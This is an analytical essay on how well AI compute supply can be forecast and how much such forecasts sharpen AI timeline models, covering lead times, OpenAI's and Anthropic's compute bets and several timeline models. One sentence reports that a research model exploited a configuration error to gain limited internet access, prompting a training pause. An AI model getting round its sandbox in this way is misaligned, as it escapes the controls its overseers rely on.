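The horizons below use the ratio of 1.5 and refer to capacity added in a year. They are judgements, because six outcomes are too few to establish a horizon statistically. Epoch AI's range for GPU dies, growth of 30 to 100 per cent a year, supports a horizon of about a year, since the high end is 1.54 times the low end after one year and 2.4 times after two. Dean's forecast passed at nine months but, for chips sold, is on course to fail at 21 months.

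Patel is willing to look further ahead. He thinks permits, land and turbine purchases support reasonable estimates, but the error bars are very large by 2035. Deposits such as Google's for turbines give some information about supply two or three years ahead, but not enough to meet a ratio of 1.5.

None of the scored forecasts was a ceiling, so every ceiling in the table rests on lead times alone.

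| Stage | Ceiling | Central estimate | Evidence for the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 2 years | About 1 year | Mainly lead times and TSMC's guidance; the scored wafer forecast failed |
| Memory | 1.5 to 2 years | About 1 year | One scored forecast, in revenue, which only just passed |
| Packaging | About 1 year | About 1 year | Mainly tool lead times; the scored forecast failed at 16 months |
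| Power and data centres | About 1 year | About 1 year for the total, less for a single site | Lead times, and five scored campus dates with delays of up to about eight months |
| Whole chain, chips sold | About 2 years | About 1 year | One scored forecast, which passed at nine months |
| Whole chain, chips running | About 2 years | Less than 1 year | The same forecast, which passed or failed depending on installation time |

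## What a supply forecast adds to a forecast of AI timelines

A forecast of AI timelines estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing all of a company's coding. Compute supply matters to this estimate because developers have consistently improved AI systems by training them with more compute. But several steps separate the world's supply of chips from what any one system can do, and people who follow fabs and power contracts know mainly about the supply.

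### From chips to a date

A forecaster starts with the world's AI compute and estimates how much of it one developer has. Part of that goes to training a new system, and the rest goes to experiments and to serving users. Multiplying the training part by algorithmic efficiency gives the system's effective compute:

effective compute = world compute × developer's share × share used for training × training time × algorithmic efficiency

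World compute is measured in operations per second. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a newer method reduces the computation needed to get the same result as an older one. The forecaster also has to estimate what a system trained with a given amount of effective compute can do, and how capable a system must be to reach the milestone.

| Step | Who knows most about it | What stays uncertain |
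|---|---|---|
| World supply | Hardware specialists | Delays, yields and later demand |
| One developer's share | Hardware specialists, in part | Rentals, and how Google and Meta divide their chips |
| Split between training, experiments and users | Researchers and managers at that developer | Changes of plan within months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Machine learning researchers | Its past rate, and even more its future one |
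| Capability from a given effective compute | Machine learning researchers, in part | Whether past trends continue |
| Threshold for the milestone | Neither | Nearly everything |

OpenAI's training runs appear to use only a small share of the world's AI compute. If installation took three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million of them, or 11 per cent, and that it split its compute that year about evenly between serving users and research and development. One calculation in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that training takes a tenth of research compute, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. That leaves about 87,000 H100-equivalents for training, roughly half of one per cent of the world's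 compute. Raising training's share of research compute to a fifth would increase OpenAI's training compute as much as doubling world supply would.

Hardware specialists can estimate some developers' shares of AI compute well. SpaceXAI keeps most of its chips in two well-known data centres, and the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for it is only 1.3 times the bottom. For Google DeepMind the ratio is 2.5, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and the systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show.

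Companies' shares of world compute also change quickly. In the forecast that accompanied AI 2027, Dean expected world compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that growth would come from its increasing share.

The leading developers' compute can't keep growing faster than world supply for long. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than world supply. World supply will therefore be a better guide to the leading developers' compute in 2030 than it is now, but no one can forecast it more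 than about a year ahead.

Machine learning researchers know more about algorithmic efficiency, but even their estimates of past progress are very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

The threshold is even harder to estimate. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability.

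Many forecasters now use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project isn't sure whether automating a developer's coding requires an 80 per cent time horizon of one month or a hundred years. The difference is about ten doublings, or six years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, and more than three years at the four-month pace that Kokotajlo thought typical of recent systems.

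### The same chips can do different work

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet its total computing power more than quadrupled in 2025. Someone who had forecast that total perfectly, and assumed that training compute would grow with it, would have expected GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Over longer periods, the largest training runs have grown faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while its sales data show that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer, using more of their chips for training, or acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

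A developer can gain compute without any increase in world supply by renting existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

A developer's internal use of AI can change much faster than the supply of compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, whereas the capacity of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. The researchers may have started from a low level, and prices only approximate the compute the agents use. But usage that kept doubling every month would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, so it would soon have to slow down or take compute from other work.

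According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a perfect forecast of 8-bit operations would have underestimated the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8. The extra capacity affects how widely companies can use AI agents, including for AI research, but it doesn't mean developers could train systems 4.6 times as large.

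A developer can also stop using its chips for training, and a supply forecast would miss this because it would still count the same chips. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted less than a month.

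### What developers' compute teams know

The teams that buy compute for large AI developers see suppliers' delivery schedules and work beside the researchers who will use the chips, so they may already combine knowledge from both. They probably know more than any outsider about their own company's compute over the next year or so.

Even so, such teams made very different bets in 2025. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), OpenAI spent heavily on compute while Anthropic held back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some of his competitors were taking too much risk. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from the first quarter to the second. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its entire compute bill for 2025, for Colossus 1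 and part of Colossus 2.

In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim concludes that Anthropic underestimated demand. His account is one-sided because it draws on OpenAI's pitch to investors. But Parekh, citing the New York Times in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, reports that Amodei has also said rapid growth greatly increased Anthropic's need for compute. If Anthropic made a mistake, it was about how much customers would want its models, not how many chips suppliers could make.

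Compute teams also can't see their competitors' orders, so they may know how much compute their own company will have next year without knowing its share of the world's. They keep most of what they know private. Whitfill and colleagues, for instance, had to take OpenAI's spending projections from a press report. The objection therefore refutes the idea that nobody combines the two kinds of knowledge, but it gives an outside forecaster little help. It also leaves the last two steps unsolved, because knowing how many chips a company will have doesn't show how capable its systems must be to automate research.

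### A three-year example

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much a better supply forecast could improve a forecast of effective compute. Suppose that in three years a developer will have 10 to 25 times as much physical compute for training, and that all the uncertainty in this range comes from supply. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. The width of each range in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its top to its bottom.

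| Growth over three years | Low | High | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 10 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 27 | 216 | 0.90 |
| Effective compute, if both are low or both high | 270 | 5,400 | 1.30 |

If the errors in forecasting compute supply (0.40) and algorithmic progress (0.90) are independent, they will often partly cancel, and their combined width is the square root of 0.40² + 0.90², or 0.99. A perfect supply forecast would narrow the range to 0.90, a reduction of about 9 per cent, while perfect knowledge of algorithmic progress would narrow it to 0.40, a reduction of about 60 per cent.

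In the middle of these ranges, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, so an uncertainty of 0.99 orders of magnitude means a little under a year of uncertainty about when a developer reaches a given level. A perfect supply forecast would reduce that uncertainty by only about a month.

A supply forecast is more useful when researchers know more precisely how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow. If they knew it would grow by 4 to 5 times a year, its range would be only 0.29 wide, and a perfect supply forecast would narrow the total range by about 40 per cent. With Whitfill and colleagues' interval of 2 to 37 times a year, a perfect supply forecast would narrow the total range by less than 1 per cent.

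The two errors also aren't independent, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI which implies that, in the long run, efficiency grows by about 9.5 per cent if research inputs grow by 10 per cent. If compute is the only input, the uncertainty about supply adds 0.38 orders of magnitude to the uncertainty about efficiency, in the same direction. A perfect supply forecast would then narrow the total range by about 24 per cent. But the same estimate gives researchers' labour two thirds of the weight, which lowers the reduction in the range to about 14 per cent.

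Epoch AI thinks a compute crunch may lead AI companies to focus on cheaper ways to serve their models. If so, better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips, and knowing the supply would matter less than one would expect from the physical numbers alone.

### Will longer lead times slow compute growth?

A supply forecast could be much more useful if it showed that the growth rate of compute would change. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times. Lead time here means the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including any construction the model requires.

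| Main task | Developer's compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

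The argument also depends on investors being cautious. A constant lead time doesn't slow growth, because builders can start the next project before the last one finishes. Even a longer lead time doesn't slow it if companies start earlier. But Epoch AI thought that investors wouldn't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because overestimating the returns would cost too much. They would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting models earned before deciding on the next, and each wait would be longer than the last.

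Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

The five-year delay is longer than a simple calculation suggests. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate but describes the adjustment only in words. The table compares several ways of counting the delays, starting from $15 billion in mid-2025.

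| How added lead time affects the trend | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| No effect | Late 2030 |
| 4 months for each tenfold increase, counted once | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months for each tenfold increase, counted once | Early 2032 |
| 1 year for each tenfold increase, counted once | Second half of 2032 |
| Each tenfold increase takes a year longer than the one before | Mid-2033 |
| Investors also wait a full lead time for each tenfold increase | Early 2036 |

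Only the last method comes close to 2035. It assumes that lead times start at two years and rise by a year with each tenfold increase. It also counts some delay twice, because the 2.2-fold trend already includes the lead times OpenAI faced while its spending was growing at that rate. A delay of two or three years therefore seems easier to justify than one of five.

The article is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. In its main argument, lead times rise by one year per tenfold increase, but it later says that they might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months". A straight line fitted to its table rises by 1.0 to 1.2 years per tenfold increase, depending on whether rented GPUs are included, so one year fits its evidence better than eight months.

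OpenAI's spending has since grown faster. The 2.2-fold rate measured growth in dollars spent, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI's president then said that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At threefold growth from the same starting point, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in spring 2029.

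Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. Investors could watch revenue from existing models, which more than tripled in one quarter for Anthropic, and apparently didn't wait for each new cluster to show results.

The longer-term argument can still hold after one year of faster growth. The shortage of N3 wafers is the kind of fab constraint that Epoch AI predicted, and developers can grow quickly during a shortage by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, compared with threefold in each of the two years before.

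Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a slowdown. If the leading developers run out of other companies' compute to take over, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, perhaps from $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. However, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that present trends in compute, investment and energy can feasibly continue to 2030. Both views could be right if the slowdown begins around the end of the decade.

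Even if growth in total compute slowed, training might not be affected for a while. Epoch AI noted in its 2025 article that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, which would leave less for experiments or customers.

### How timeline models use compute

Whitfill and colleagues give compute the most direct role. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as developers spend more compute on experiments. Slower compute growth therefore affects AI progress twice, because developers train smaller systems and also discover fewer better methods. From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the time horizon grew at fairly steady rates, which gives a simple rule:

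future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

All three growth rates are logarithmic. If the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every fourteen months.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use much the same algorithms, so they differ mostly in compute. Within a family, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. After adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training data, the researchers found that a single slope explained 95 per cent of the variation within the families. This supports the link from training compute to ability, but it comes from only two families and doesn't test the claim that algorithms improve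 in proportion to experiment compute.

They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. They also found weak evidence that extra compute brings smaller gains as systems grow. If it does, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

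METR was less pessimistic when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more work on algorithms partly making up for it. The recent record also fits the proportional rule poorly. The time horizon seems to have grown faster since 2024, but OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Kokotajlo's favoured explanation is that developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts. If so, the trend changed because developers used compute differently, and growth may slow again once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute.

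METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, describes a model in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. The share of research tasks they can do depends on effective compute:

share of tasks = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI systems can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly further gains lead to more automation. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. His median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032.

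Kwa found that this date depends most on v and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. But he used a single path for compute, so his sensitivity analysis doesn't measure how much the date depends on supply. His formula can be used to estimate this roughly. At the start of 2026, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate stays constant, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes 2.7 to 7.5 years, depending on v. If compute doubles each year instead and software progress stays the same, it takes 3.0 to 8.4 years.

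Slower compute growth therefore adds 4 to 10 months, while the uncertainty about v spans almost five years. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must rise by between about a thousandfold and 240-million-fold. The full effect of slower compute growth would be larger than calculated here, because researchers also use compute to improve software.

The AI Futures Project's model combines time horizons with the automation of research. With median inputs, the new version forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the version the project used for AI 2027. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the change, and including the compute that researchers need for experiments accounts for about another. Most of the rest comes from assuming that AI assistance helps less before that milestone.

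| Model | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projected spending replaces the past trend | 4 years later for month-long tasks at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% |
| METR, simple calculation | Compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold | 4 to 10 months later |
| AI Futures Project | Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| AI Futures Project | Experiments require compute | About 1 year later |

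Assumptions about capability can move the AI Futures Project's dates further than any realistic correction to next year's chip supply would. In Kokotajlo's version, fully automated coding arrives five years later if the time horizon follows a steady exponential instead of a curve that steepens. Kwa found that changing the one input that controls this curve could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Errors in a supply forecast matter more when they last for many years. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model that also included the automation of AI research, originally put artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A good supply forecast would have prevented part of that error,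 though the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate.

Slower supply growth also makes the other uncertainties span more years. If a forecaster's estimate of the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the date is uncertain by about 11 months. If growth falls to fourfold a year, the date is uncertain by about 20 months. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly why its later dates are more spread out, since it expects compute and staff to grow more slowly further into the future. Evidence about a slowdown around 2030, such as the limit on EUV tools, is therefore more useful to a timeline forecast than a more precise estimate of next year's chip count.

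Whitfill and colleagues get longer delays largely because they assume that a shortage of compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, however many human or AI researchers a developer has. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, because training compute remains important. But if AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without more chips, progress might continue despite a shortage, and a supply forecast would be a poor guide to when AI advances will arrive. Forecasters can't find out whether this is possible by tracking fabs and power contracts, because it is a question about machine learning.
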